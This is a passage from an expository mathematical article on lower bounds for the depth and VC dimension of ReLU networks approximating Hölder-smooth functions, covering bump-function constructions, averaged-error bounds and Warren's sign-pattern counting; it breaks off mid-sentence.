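# Lower bounds on network depth for approximating Hölder-smooth functions

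## What does a lower bound on network depth say?

A lower bound on network depth is a theorem that any network design needs at least a certain number of layers to approximate every function in a given collection to within a given accuracy ε. Such bounds belong to approximation theory, which studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. The main tool for proving these bounds, the VC dimension, comes from statistical learning theory.

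The question grew out of the universal approximation theorems of 1989. Cybenko, and separately Hornik and colleagues, proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. Nagler (2026) points out in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* that these results are qualitative and do not determine how large the network must become as the accuracy improves. The single layer may have to be enormous. If a designer fixes the number of units per layer in advance, adding layers is the only way to make the network more capable, so the question becomes how many layers it needs.

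### Networks

A feedforward neural network computes a function in stages. The input is a vector x of d numbers. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies these numbers by coefficients, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The units of the next layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and so on. The final output is a weighted sum plus a bias, with no activation function. Most of the theory concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols, with x₀ = x,

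x_ℓ = σ(A_ℓ x_(ℓ-1) + b_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L, and Φ(x) = A_(L+1) x_L + b_(L+1),

where the A's are matrices, the b's are bias vectors, and σ acts on each coordinate separately.

The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width N is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. W is the number of weights, which are all the adjustable numbers, including biases. Petersen and Zech (2025) count depth and width the same way in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, the source of the original depth argument, also counts the input and output as layers, so depth 3 in that paper is L = 1 here.

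If every hidden layer has N units, each connected to all units of the previous layer, then the first hidden layer has dN + N weights, each later hidden layer has N² + N, and a single output has N + 1. For a deep network the total is of order N²L, so at fixed width the number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of layers.

A small case makes this concrete. The function

h(x) = σ(2x) - σ(4x - 2)

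is a network with one input, one hidden layer of two units, and seven weights (some of them zero). On the interval from 0 to 1 its graph is a tent: it climbs from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and comes back down. Feeding the output into another copy of h gives two tents, and each further copy doubles the number. Petersen and Zech use this construction, due to Telgarsky, to show how much depth can achieve: n hidden layers of width 2 produce 2^(n-1) teeth. Ten layers give 512. A single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to draw the same graph, because each unit contributes at most one corner.

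### Targets and errors

The targets come from a Hölder ball, a set of functions on the unit cube [0,1]^d with a limit on their size and roughness. The number s > 0 measures smoothness. For s up to 1, a function f belongs to the ball if

|f(x)| ≤ 1 and |f(x) - f(y)| ≤ ‖x - y‖^s for all x and y in the cube.

Nagler takes ‖x - y‖ to be the largest difference in any coordinate, while Petersen and Zech use Euclidean distance, which changes only constants. When s = 1, the condition describes bounded functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, meaning that their graphs are nowhere steeper than slope 1. In one dimension, |x - 1/2| is such a function. The slope of √x grows without limit near zero, so √x fails the condition for s = 1, but it belongs to the larger ball with s = 1/2.

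For s above 1, the condition applies to the derivatives. Let m be the largest whole number strictly below s. The function must have continuous partial derivatives up to order m, and it and all these derivatives must stay between -1 and 1. The derivatives of order m must also satisfy the inequality above with exponent s - m. For s = 2, the first derivatives must exist and be Lipschitz. The function x²/2 qualifies on [0,1] because its derivative is x. The function |x - 1/2| no longer qualifies, because its slope jumps from -1 to 1 at the midpoint.

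Petersen and Zech state their lower bound for whole-number smoothness k and functions whose derivatives up to order k are continuous, a slightly smaller class than Nagler's. A lower bound for the smaller class also holds for the larger one, because any architecture that can approximate the larger class can also approximate the smaller class inside it.

Closeness means uniform error, the largest gap between target and network over all inputs:

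‖f - Φ‖_∞ = max over x in [0,1]^d of |f(x) - Φ(x)|.

Uniform error is a strict standard because the network must be close to its target at every point. Suppose a network on [0,1] matches its target except on an interval of length 0.001, where the gap between them is a triangular spike of height 1. The average gap is 0.0005, but the uniform error is 1.

Finally, the results leave constants unspecified. For two quantities a and b that depend on ε, "a is at least of order b", written a ≳ b, means that some constant c > 0 gives a ≥ c·b for every ε between 0 and 1. The constant may depend on d, on s and on a width held fixed, but not on ε. Conversely, a = O(b) means that a ≤ C·b for some constant C, and a ≍ b means that both hold. Such a bound gives a rate of growth. If L ≳ ε^(-2), halving ε quadruples the lower bound on depth, but calculating how many layers the bound requires at ε = 0.01 takes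 a value for c.

### One architecture for every target

An architecture fixes a network's activation function, layers and connections, but leaves its weights free. The meaning of a depth bound depends on when each choice is made, which one can picture as a game between a designer and an adversary.

1. The designer, knowing ε, picks one architecture.
2. The adversary picks any function f in the Hölder ball.
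3. The designer, now knowing f, fills in the weights.
4. The adversary picks the input x at which the gap is largest.

The architecture succeeds if the gap is at most ε however the adversary plays. In Nagler's notation the requirement is that

sup over f in the ball, inf over networks Φ with the given architecture, of ‖f - Φ‖_∞

be at most ε, where sup is the worst case and inf the best achievable. (An infimum need not be attained, a detail that affects no rate.) The lower bound is a floor on the depth of every architecture that succeeds. Turned round, it is a statement about failure: if an architecture is too shallow, some function in the ball stays more than ε away from it whatever the weights. That function may depend on the architecture and on ε. The theorem does not single out one function that is hard for all networks.

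The designer may give two nearly identical targets completely different weights. Yarotsky contrasts this with an older theorem of DeVore and colleagues, which assumes that the weights vary continuously with the target. Under that assumption a network needs at least order ε^(-d/s) weights, whereas Yarotsky's general lower bound is only ε^(-d/(2s)).

The problem changes again if the architecture can be chosen after f. For Lipschitz functions on [0,1], Yarotsky built networks with four hidden layers and O(1/(ε ln(1/ε))) weights whose wiring depends on the target function. That is fewer than the order 1/ε weights that a single architecture needs when its weights are chosen continuously. Yarotsky also proved that adapting the architecture does not make every function easy to approximate. For each d and each whole number s, there is one fixed function for which the number of hidden units must reach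 ε^(-d/(9s)) at a sequence of accuracies shrinking to zero. The exponent is much weaker because the result concerns a single function.

Many individual functions need far smaller networks than the worst case. A ReLU network can approximate x² on [0,1] to within ε with depth and number of weights both O(ln(1/ε)), and the same logarithmic rates hold for fixed polynomials in several variables. There are also lower bounds for individual functions. Yarotsky showed that for any nonlinear function with continuous second derivatives, a network with L hidden layers needs at least order ε^(-1/(2L)) units. Unlike the exponent in worst-case bounds, this one does not depend on the dimension d.

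Depth bounds also concern only whether suitable weights exist, not whether training, the procedure that adjusts weights to fit examples, will find them. If no suitable weights exist, no training method can find them, however much data it has. But training may still miss a target that the architecture is deep enough to represent. Petersen and Zech explain that training minimises an average loss on a finite sample, that this loss is typically not a convex function of the weights, and that gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching its minimum. They also give an example in which typical weights don't show the benefit that depth makes possible. They drew random weights for two ReLU networks with two inputs, one with two hidden layers of ten units and the other with five hidden layers of five. The networks had 114 and 110 linear regions respectively (regions on which the function is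 flat or evenly sloped), so the extra depth produced no visible gain, although the largest possible number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Proving that no weights work requires a measure of how varied an architecture's functions can be. There are 2^n ways to mark n points with pluses and minuses. A class of functions shatters the points if, for every such marking, it contains a function that is positive at the pluses and negative at the minuses. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set of points it shatters.

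Lines in the plane are the standard example. The functions are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the sign of such a function shows which side of a line a point is on. Lines shatter any three points that form a triangle. Two of the eight markings give all three points the same sign, and a line that misses the triangle produces these. The other six separate one corner from the other two, which a line can always do.

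For any four points, there is a way to mark them plus and minus that no line can separate. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on a segment between two of them, no line separates it from the other three, because any half-plane that contains those three also contains it. Otherwise the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. No line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Only *some* set of three points has to be separable under every marking, so the VC dimension is still 3 even though no line separates the middle of three points in a row from both its neighbours.

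Here the VC dimension equals the number of weights, w₁, w₂ and b. Petersen and Zech warn that this is not a general rule, since the functions sin(wx) have a single weight w but infinite VC dimension. A large VC dimension is necessary for accurate approximation, which is all a lower bound uses, but it is not sufficient. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) gives the functions cos(ax) as an example of a class that has a large VC dimension but approximates Hölder functions badly for every choice of a.

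### The curse of dimensionality

How varied must the functions be? Divide the unit cube into small cubes of side ε^(1/s). There are about M = ε^(-1/s) of them along each edge, and so about

M^d = ε^(-d/s)

in total. When s is at most 1, a function in the Hölder ball changes by at most (ε^(1/s))^s = ε within one cell, so a table with one value per cell describes it to accuracy ε. For larger s a single value per cell is too crude, but a Taylor polynomial of degree m in each cell brings the error down to order ε. Smoother functions allow larger cells, and fewer of them.

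The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension d. At ε = 0.1 and s = 1, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two, and ten billion in ten. This growth, where the required resources scale as a power of 1/ε with an exponent proportional to d, is called the curse of dimensionality. Petersen and Zech note that it is unavoidable for classical smoothness classes. More smoothness helps because the exponent depends only on the ratio d/s. With s = 2, the ten-dimensional count falls to a hundred thousand.

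### The bound

For ReLU networks of fixed width, the central result is

L ≥ c · ε^(-d/(2s)),

where c > 0 depends on d, s and the width. Yarotsky proved the corresponding floor for the number of weights, and Petersen and Zech spell out what it means for depth. The table shows how the two powers grow at ε = 0.01, with constants left out.

| Dimension d | Smoothness s | Grid cells, ε^(-d/s) | Depth scale, ε^(-d/(2s)) |
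|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 10^8 | 10^4 |
| 4 | 2 | 10^4 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^10 | 10^5 |

The required depth scales as the square root of the number of cells, so a deep, narrow network can need far fewer layers than there are cells. The survey *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) reports that deep networks attain the doubled rate, so this saving is achievable. Nagler's networks have uniform error of order (N²L² log N)^(-s/d), which at fixed width is of order L^(-2s/d). Setting this equal to ε and solving for L gives a depth of ε^(-d/(2s)), which matches the lower bound, so the exponent in the lower bound cannot be improved.

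The proof has three steps. First, an architecture that comes within ε of every function in the ball can also be made to produce any pattern of labels on a grid of about ε^(-d/s) points, so its VC dimension must be at least of order ε^(-d/s). Second, the VC dimension of a ReLU architecture with W weights is at most of order W². According to *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), networks reach this limit only when the width is fixed and the depth grows. Third, at fixed width W is of order L, so the limit is of order L². L² must therefore be at least of order ε^(-d/s), and taking the square root gives the formula for depth.

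## Why must an accurate network be able to memorise arbitrary labels?

For any pattern of signs on a fine grid, the Hölder ball contains a function whose small bumps have those signs. A network that differs from this function everywhere by less than the height of the bumps has the same signs on the grid.

Lipschitz functions on [0,1] illustrate this. We split the interval into four cells of length 1/4 and put a tent with sides of slope 1 over each cell, so that it rises from zero to 1/8 at the midpoint and falls back to zero. We can then turn any of the tents upside down. The resulting function is never steeper than slope 1, so it belongs to the Hölder ball with s = 1. There are 2^4 = 16 such functions, one for each choice of signs at the four midpoints.

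Suppose an architecture can approximate every function in the ball to within 0.1. At the midpoint of an upright tent the target equals 0.125, so the network's output is at least 0.025. At the midpoint of an inverted tent the output is at most -0.025. The network therefore has the correct sign at all four midpoints, whichever of the 16 targets it approximates. This means the architecture shatters the four points, so its VC dimension is at least 4.

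In d dimensions the tents become pyramids on a grid of 4^d cells, and the same argument applies. In two dimensions there are 16 points and 65,536 targets, and in ten dimensions there are more than a million points.

### Bumps for any smoothness

Tents have corners, so they fail for s above 1. For the general case Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in Lp norm*, use a smooth bump function, a hill that is zero outside a small region:

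φ(x) = exp(-‖x‖² / (1 - ‖x‖²)) for ‖x‖ < 1, and φ(x) = 0 otherwise.

It equals 1 at the origin and has derivatives of every order, provided ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length. (Their appendix names the largest-coordinate norm, which would put creases in φ.)

Divide the unit cube into M^d cells of side 1/M with centres c_j, and choose a sign χ_j = ±1 for each cell. The target is

f_χ(x) = η · Σ_j χ_j φ(2M(x - c_j)).

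The factor 2M shrinks each bump to radius 1/(2M), so the bumps fit inside their cells and don't overlap. The bumps have height η, and we need to find how large η can be.

Let m again be the largest whole number strictly below s. Write ‖φ‖_s for the smallest number that bounds φ, its derivatives up to order m, and the ratio |D^m φ(x) - D^m φ(y)| / ‖x - y‖^(s-m) for every derivative D^m of order m. Then the height

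η = (2M)^(-s) / (2‖φ‖_s)

keeps every f_χ in the Hölder ball. Three checks confirm this.

1. *Size of the derivatives.* Each differentiation brings out a factor 2M. A derivative of order k ≤ m is therefore at most η(2M)^k ‖φ‖_s, which is at most 1/2.
2. *Two points in the same cell.* Rescaling by 2M stretches their distance by the same factor. The order-m derivatives differ by at most η(2M)^m ‖φ‖_s (2M‖x - y‖)^(s-m), which equals ½‖x - y‖^(s-m).
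3. *Two points in different cells.* The bump around x vanishes at y, along with its derivatives. By the estimate in check 2, which holds for a single bump and any two points, its order-m derivative at x is at most ½‖x - y‖^(s-m). The same is true of the other bump at y, so the two together contribute at most ‖x - y‖^(s-m).

All 2^(M^d) sign patterns thus give legitimate targets, with bumps whose height is a constant times M^(-s). If an architecture approximates the whole ball to within some ε < η, then for each pattern it has a network whose sign at every centre matches the target's. It shatters all M^d centres. The largest M for which η still exceeds ε is of order ε^(-1/s), and so

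VCdim ≥ c · ε^(-d/s),

where c > 0 depends only on d and s.

This argument applies to any class of functions, including polynomials and splines as well as neural networks. Its contrapositive also gives a target that the class cannot approximate well. If a class has VC dimension below M^d, it cannot produce some sign pattern χ on the centres. Every function in the class then has the wrong sign, or the value zero, at some centre, so it differs from the corresponding f_χ by at least η there.

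### What the constants do

Shen, Yang and Zhang give an explicit version for s up to 1 in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*. If a class with VC dimension at least 1 approximates the Hölder ball to within ε, then

VCdim ≥ (9ε)^(-d/s), or equivalently, error ≥ VCdim^(-s/d) / 9.

Their bumps are pyramids of height (1/(2M))^s / 2, and they take M to be (9ε/2)^(-1/s) rounded down to a whole number, so the pyramids are at least 9ε/8 high. The extra ε/8 is needed because the error measure ignores negligible sets of points, so the signs have to be compared near the centres instead of exactly at them. Rounding down can reduce M by up to a factor of 2, which turns 9/2 into 9.

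The table gives the formula's values for Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions. The last column gives the number of slope-1 pyramids from the start of this section, using the largest M for which their height 1/(2M) exceeds ε (M = 4, 9 and 49).

| Accuracy ε | Grid cells, ε^(-10) | VC dimension required by (9ε)^(-10) | VC dimension required by slope-1 pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^10 | 3 | 10^6 |
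| 0.05 | 10^13 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 0.01 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^16 |

At ε = 0.1 the explicit formula requires a VC dimension of only about 3, which is a very weak bound, since linear functions of ten variables already have VC dimension 11. Slope-1 pyramids show that the true requirement is at least a million. Much of the gap comes from rounding. At this accuracy the proof uses M = 2 and so shatters 2^10 = 1,024 points, but its last simplification replaces that number with 0.9^(-10).

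A constant that multiplies ε is raised to the power d/s in the bound on the VC dimension, and here 9^10 is about 3.5 billion. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, proves a similar bound for Lipschitz targets with 1/32 in place of 1/9. That proof leaves gaps between the tents, which makes the Hölder condition easier to check but lowers the tents. Both theorems are correct, but the difference of a factor of less than 4 in the error bound becomes a factor of about 300,000 in the VC dimension required in ten dimensions.

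The bump argument therefore reliably shows how fast the requirement grows as ε shrinks, but not how large it is. Going from ε = 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the requirement by 5^10, roughly ten million, whatever the constant.

### Why roughness acts like extra dimensions

The bumps also show why only the ratio d/s matters. A function of smoothness s needs a radius of about ε^(1/s) to rise to ε and return to zero, so about ε^(-1/s) bumps fit along each edge of the cube and about ε^(-d/s) fit in the whole cube. At ε = 0.01, about 100 bumps fit along an edge for Lipschitz functions (s = 1), and about 10,000 for s = 1/2.

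A function on the interval with s = 1/2 can therefore have about as many free signs as a Lipschitz function on a square, where 100 × 100 bumps fit. Halving s or doubling d doubles the exponent, which squares the number of bumps. Functions with s = 2 in ten dimensions have the same exponent as Lipschitz functions in five.

The equivalence covers only exponents. The norm ‖φ‖_s grows quickly with s because a bump that flattens smoothly at its edge has large higher derivatives. So at moderate accuracy, very smooth bumps are much lower than M^(-s).

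### A large VC dimension is not enough

The bump argument runs in one direction only. The functions cos(ax), the counterexample of Shen, Yang and Zhang, show how completely the converse fails.

To see that the VC dimension is infinite, take the points x_j = 4^(-j) for j = 1, …, n. Encode the desired signs as digits, with b_j = 0 for a plus and b_j = 1 for a minus, and set

a = π · (4b_1 + 4²b_2 + … + 4^n b_n).

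In the product a·x_j, the terms with index above j are multiples of 4π, so they don't change the cosine. The term with index j is π·b_j, and the terms with lower index add up to less than π/3. For a plus, the remaining angle is therefore between 0 and π/3, and the cosine is at least 1/2. For a minus, the angle is between π and 4π/3, and the cosine is at most -1/2. For example, the signs minus, plus, minus give a = 68π, and the cosines at 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 are -1, 0.71 and -0.98. Since n was arbitrary, a single adjustable parameter is enough to memorise any number of labels.

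But every function in the class equals 1 at x = 0, so none comes within 1 of the zero function. The class also fails to approximate zero on average, because the root-mean-square value of cos(ax) on [0,1] is above 0.6 for every a.

This is possible because the VC dimension depends only on whether *some* set of points of a given size can take every labelling, while approximating the Hölder ball requires every labelling on an evenly spaced grid. The shattered points instead crowd towards zero, each four times closer than the one before. On the M midpoints of a regular grid, the signs of cos(ax) depend on a only through the angle a/(2M), and as this angle goes once around the circle, the signs change at no more than 2M² places. With ten midpoints, the class therefore produces at most 200 of the 1,024 patterns.

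Kratsios, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation Rates and VC-Dimension Bounds for (P)ReLU MLP Mixture of Experts*, point out that many networks with highly oscillating activation functions have infinite VC dimension and also approximate at rates that escape the curse of dimensionality. Because their VC dimension is infinite, the lower bound doesn't constrain these networks.

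### When only the average error is small

The bump argument compares signs at chosen points, and uniform error guarantees that the network is accurate there. Averaged error gives no such guarantee. The usual measure is the L^p norm

‖f - Φ‖_p = (∫ |f(x) - Φ(x)|^p dx)^(1/p),

with the integral taken over the unit cube and p a finite number of at least 1. For p = 1 this is the mean gap and for p = 2 the root-mean-square gap. Larger values of p give more weight to large gaps.

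Suppose the target function consists of ten tents of height 0.05 on [0,1], with any signs, and a network matches it exactly except for a triangular spike of width 0.0001 at each midpoint, where the output reaches the negative of the target's value. All ten labels are wrong, but the mean gap is only 10 × ½ × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00005, a thousandth of the tents' height. Narrower spikes make the mean gap arbitrarily small.

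This left open whether a smaller network might be enough when only the average error matters. The survey *Neural Network Approximation* listed lower bounds for averaged error as an open problem and held that VC dimension theory could not supply them. Achour and colleagues showed that it can, by counting how many target functions are far apart on average instead of tracking individual signs.

Two bump functions that differ in only one sign are close on average, so we need sign patterns that differ in many cells. If there are n = M^d cells, the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma gives more than e^(n/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the cells. To prove it, we select patterns one at a time from the 2^n possible ones, and after each selection we discard every pattern that differs from the selected one in fewer than n/4 cells. By a standard estimate, each selection removes at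 most 2^(0.812n) patterns, so we can select at least 2^(0.188n), which is more than e^(n/8).

Where two signs differ, the gap between the two functions is twice the bump. A quarter of the cells is a fixed share of the cube, so the averaged distance between any two selected functions is at least a constant times M^(-s), the same order as the height. Choosing M to make this distance larger than 3ε gives

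at least exp(c · ε^(-d/s)) functions in the Hölder ball, each more than 3ε from all the others.

The largest possible size of such a collection is called a packing number. It is closely related to metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. Two functions more than 2ε apart can't share a ball, so a cover needs at least as many balls as there are functions in a collection with that separation.

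Suppose each selected target has a network within ε of it. Any two distinct targets are more than 3ε apart, so by the triangle inequality their networks are more than ε apart. The architecture must therefore contain at least exp(c · ε^(-d/s)) functions that are all more than ε apart from one another.

The last step requires the pseudo-dimension, a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest n for which there are points x_1, …, x_n and thresholds r_1, …, r_n such that, however the points are marked plus or minus, some function in the class is at or above r_i at every x_i marked plus and below r_i at every x_i marked minus. VC dimension is the case in which every threshold is zero.

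The VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension can differ. If we add 2 to each of the 16 tent functions at the start of this section, they are all positive, so none produces a minus anywhere and their VC dimension is 0. But with every threshold at 2, the four midpoints again take all 16 markings, so the pseudo-dimension is 4. For networks, the two measures are nearly interchangeable. A slightly larger network can take the threshold as an extra input and subtract it from the output, so the pseudo-dimension of the original network is at most the VC dimension of the larger one. Upper bounds on the VC dimension of networks therefore also give upper bounds on their pseudo-dimension.

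A theorem of Mendelson from 2002 connects this capacity to the count of separated functions. For a class with values between -1 and 1 and pseudo-dimension P, it implies

log(number of functions more than ε apart on average) ≤ C · P · log²(4P/ε).

Roughly, this is because functions that differ on average also differ on a large random sample of inputs, and a class with a small pseudo-dimension can produce only a limited number of distinguishable lists of values there. Mendelson's own statement uses the fat-shattering dimension, which requires the functions to lie above or below their thresholds by a margin and is never larger than the pseudo-dimension. Network outputs need not lie between -1 and 1, so Achour and colleagues clip them to this range. Clipping never increases the error, because the targets lie in the same range, and it doesn't raise the fat-shattering dimension.

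Comparing the two counts gives c · ε^(-d/s) ≤ C · P · log²(4P/ε), and therefore

P ≥ c′ · ε^(-d/s) / log²(1/ε)

for small ε. The exponent is the one from the uniform case, and the price of averaging is a logarithmic factor.

The average error never exceeds the uniform error, so any network that achieves a given uniform error also achieves that average error. The lower bounds for the two errors also agree up to logarithmic factors, so Hölder balls are essentially as hard to approximate on average as they are uniformly, and much smaller networks do not suffice for average error. This is because the bump functions are hard to approximate on a fixed fraction of the cube, so accuracy on the rest of the cube cannot make the average error small.

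### A general theorem, and monotone functions

The same steps work for any set of targets with values in a fixed interval. Suppose that the logarithm of its packing number is at least of order ε^(-κ). Achour and colleagues prove that a class with pseudo-dimension P then has a worst-case averaged error of at least

c · P^(-1/κ) · (log P)^(-2/κ),

as long as this is below some fixed level. The inputs can follow any probability distribution, provided that the packing estimate holds for the same distribution. For Hölder balls and uniformly distributed inputs, κ = d/s. The 2026 theorem on Transformers also uses averaged error, so a comparison of signs at fixed points would not be enough there.

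Averaging can make a real difference, for example with monotone functions. These are functions from [0,1]^d to [0,1] that never decrease when an input increases, just as a car's braking distance never falls when its speed or load goes up. They can jump, and in two or more dimensions the jumps can lie along curved surfaces.

Achour and colleagues prove that when d ≥ 2, every network architecture with the Heaviside activation function, which outputs 0 or 1, has a uniform error of at least 1/2 on some monotone function. For example, let f be 0 on the quarter disc x₁² + x₂² < 1 and 1 elsewhere. A Heaviside network is constant on each of finitely many regions with straight edges. Each straight line meets the circle at most twice, so some point of the arc lies strictly inside a region. Near that point f takes both values while the network takes only one, so the network's error is at least 1/2 on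 one side of the arc.

For averaged error, approximation becomes possible, at a rate that depends on p. The entropy exponent, due to Gao and Wellner, is

κ = max(d, (d - 1)p).

The term (d - 1)p comes from the jumps. A monotone function can be 0 below a diagonal surface and 1 above it. About M^(d-1) cells of side 1/M lie along the surface, and the function can be set to 0 or 1 in each of them independently and stay monotone. Changing a quarter of these choices alters the function by 1 on a volume of order 1/M, which is an L^p distance of order M^(-1/p). Setting this distance equal to ε gives M of order ε^(-p), and hence about ε^(-(d-1)p) free choices.

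In three dimensions, κ is 3 for the mean gap, 4 for the root-mean-square gap and 20 for p = 10. As p grows, large gaps count for more and the guaranteed rate of improvement falls towards zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result for uniform error. For Hölder balls, κ stays at d/s for every p because their functions have no jumps where errors can concentrate.

For Heaviside networks with W weights, the theorem gives an error of at least order W^(-1/κ), up to logarithmic factors, and Achour and colleagues construct networks with two hidden layers that attain this bound. They leave open whether their bound for ReLU networks is also attainable. The constructions that work for Hölder balls rely on the target being smooth within small cells, but a monotone function need not be smooth there.

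### Removing the logarithm

Jonathan Siegel's *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* avoids the logarithmic loss for ReLU networks and Hölder balls. It again uses signs, but compares them on every shifted copy of the grid at once. The method requires the class to be translation-invariant, meaning that if it contains g(x), it also contains g(x - v) for every fixed vector v. ReLU networks have this property because the biases of the first layer can absorb a shift of the input.

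The proof begins with a grid of n = M^d cells, where n is at least ten times the VC dimension of the class. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then implies that the class can produce at most 2^(0.47n) of the 2^n possible sign patterns on n points. For example, a class of VC dimension 100 can produce at most a fraction of about 2^(-530) of the patterns on a grid of 1,000 points. Almost all patterns are therefore missing, whereas the simple bump argument needed only one missing pattern.

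For each pattern the network can produce, at most 2^(0.47n) patterns differ from it in at most a tenth of the cells. The network can produce at most 2^(0.47n) patterns, so at most 2^(0.94n) of the 2^n possible patterns are this close to a producible one. Some pattern therefore differs from the network's signs in more than a tenth of the cells, whatever weights the network has. Let f be the bump function with this pattern of signs.

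Now slide the grid by an offset smaller than one cell. Translation invariance ensures that the class produces exactly the same set of patterns on the shifted grid. At every offset, then, the network has the wrong sign in at least a tenth of the cells, and wherever its sign is wrong the gap is at least the height of the bump at that point. The offsets together sweep out the whole cube, which gives

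∫ |f - Φ|^p dx ≥ (1/10) · ∫ |f|^p dx.

Every network in the class therefore approximates f with an error of at least a fixed fraction of f's size, which is of order M^(-s). The averaged error is at least c · VCdim^(-s/d), with no logarithmic factor. Thin spikes no longer matter, because they affect the signs at only a few offsets.

Siegel notes that the approach of Achour and colleagues applies more widely but introduces the extra logarithms, and leaves open whether translation invariance is necessary.

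The derivatives of the hard function f are bounded everywhere, so the lower bound extends to larger sets of targets. Sobolev balls limit the average size of the derivatives instead of their maximum, and Besov balls measure smoothness through averaged differences between nearby values. Both contain scaled versions of f, and enlarging the set of targets can't reduce the worst-case error. The lower bound also can't be improved by much. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, constructs ReLU networks of width N and depth L with averaged error of order (NL)^(-2s/d) up to logarithms, provided that 1/q - 1/p < s/d, where q and p are the exponents used to average the derivatives and the error, respectively. Given how many labels such a network can memorise, this matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

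## How many labels can a network of given width and depth memorise?

The bump argument gives a minimum for the VC dimension of any accurate architecture. To turn this into a minimum size, we need the largest VC dimension that a network of a given size can have. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L hidden layers is at most of order WL log W, and they built networks that come close to this limit.

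### Counting sign patterns

For n fixed inputs, each choice of weights gives a pattern of signs in the network's outputs. The network shatters the inputs if varying the weights produces all 2^n possible patterns. So if the number of patterns it can produce grows more slowly than 2^n, there is a limit to how many points it can shatter.

The main tool is a theorem about polynomials that Hugh Warren proved in 1968. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, it concerns m polynomials of degree at most D in p variables, with p ≤ m. Their signs form at most

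2 · (2emD/p)^p

patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. Lines in the plane, across which polynomials of degree 1 in two variables change sign, show why there are so few. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 patterns of pluses and minuses occur. Warren's formula gives about 148,000, which is too high but tiny compared with 2^100 ≈ 10^30.

The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise polynomial in its weights, because each unit outputs either zero or its input. It is a single polynomial on any region of weight space where no unit switches between the two at any of the n inputs. The proof constructs such regions layer by layer.

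1. *First layer.* At each input, a unit receives a weighted sum plus a bias, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. With N units and n inputs there are nN such polynomials. Warren's theorem limits their sign patterns, and each pattern defines a region on which every first-layer unit is either on or off at each input.
2. *Second layer.* On one of these regions, every first-layer output is zero or a fixed polynomial of degree 1. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its units receive polynomials of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. Their signs split each region further.
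3. *Layer ℓ.* The units receive polynomials of degree at most ℓ in W_ℓ variables, where W_ℓ is the number of weights in layers 1 to ℓ. This splits each existing region into at most 2(2e·nN·ℓ/W_ℓ)^(W_ℓ) parts.
4. *Output.* On each final region, the n outputs are polynomials of degree at most L + 1 in all W weights. Their signs form at most 2(2en(L + 1)/W)^W patterns.

Since W_ℓ is at least Nℓ, no bracket exceeds 2en. Multiplying over the layers gives

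number of patterns ≤ 2^(L+1) · (2en)^(W_1 + … + W_L + W).

If the network shatters the n inputs, the left side is 2^n, and taking logarithms gives

n ≤ L + 1 + (W_1 + … + W_L + W) · log₂(2en).

The sum in brackets is at most (L + 1)W, and the n inside the logarithm affects only the constant, so n is at most of order WL log W. (Warren's theorem needs at least as many polynomials as variables, which is true when n ≥ W. When n < W, there is nothing to prove.)

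Depth enters through the sum W_1 + … + W_L + W. A weight in the first layer affects the input of every later unit, so it contributes L + 1 to the sum, while a weight in the output layer contributes only 1. Bartlett and colleagues take this as a sign that weights near the input add more capacity. The degree of the polynomials also grows with depth, but it appears only inside a logarithm.

In networks with the Heaviside activation function, by contrast, each unit's output is 0 or 1 and is constant on each region, so the inputs to the next layer's units depend only on that layer's own weights. Each weight is therefore counted in only one layer, and the VC dimension is at most of order W log W at any depth.

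### A network with four weights

Bartlett and colleagues use a toy network with one input, two hidden units and no biases:

y = w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x).

We can work out its VC dimension by hand. For the inputs 1 and -1, the signs of w₁ and w₂ determine which units are on, so they divide the weight space into four regions. In each region, the outputs are polynomials of degree at most 2 in the weights.

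| Region | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 | w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ | 0 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ < 0 | w₁w₃ | -w₂w₄ |
| w₁ < 0, w₂ > 0 | w₂w₄ | -w₁w₃ |
| w₁ < 0, w₂ < 0 | 0 | -w₁w₃ - w₂w₄ |

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = -1, the outputs are w₃ and w₄, which can have any signs, so the network shatters the two points. It can't shatter any three points, so its VC dimension is exactly 2. Any two positive inputs give outputs of the same sign, as do any two negative inputs, and the output at zero is always zero.

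The general method gives a much larger number. For n inputs, the first layer produces 2n polynomials of degree 1 in two variables, and the output layer produces n polynomials of degree 2 in four variables. Warren's theorem allows at most
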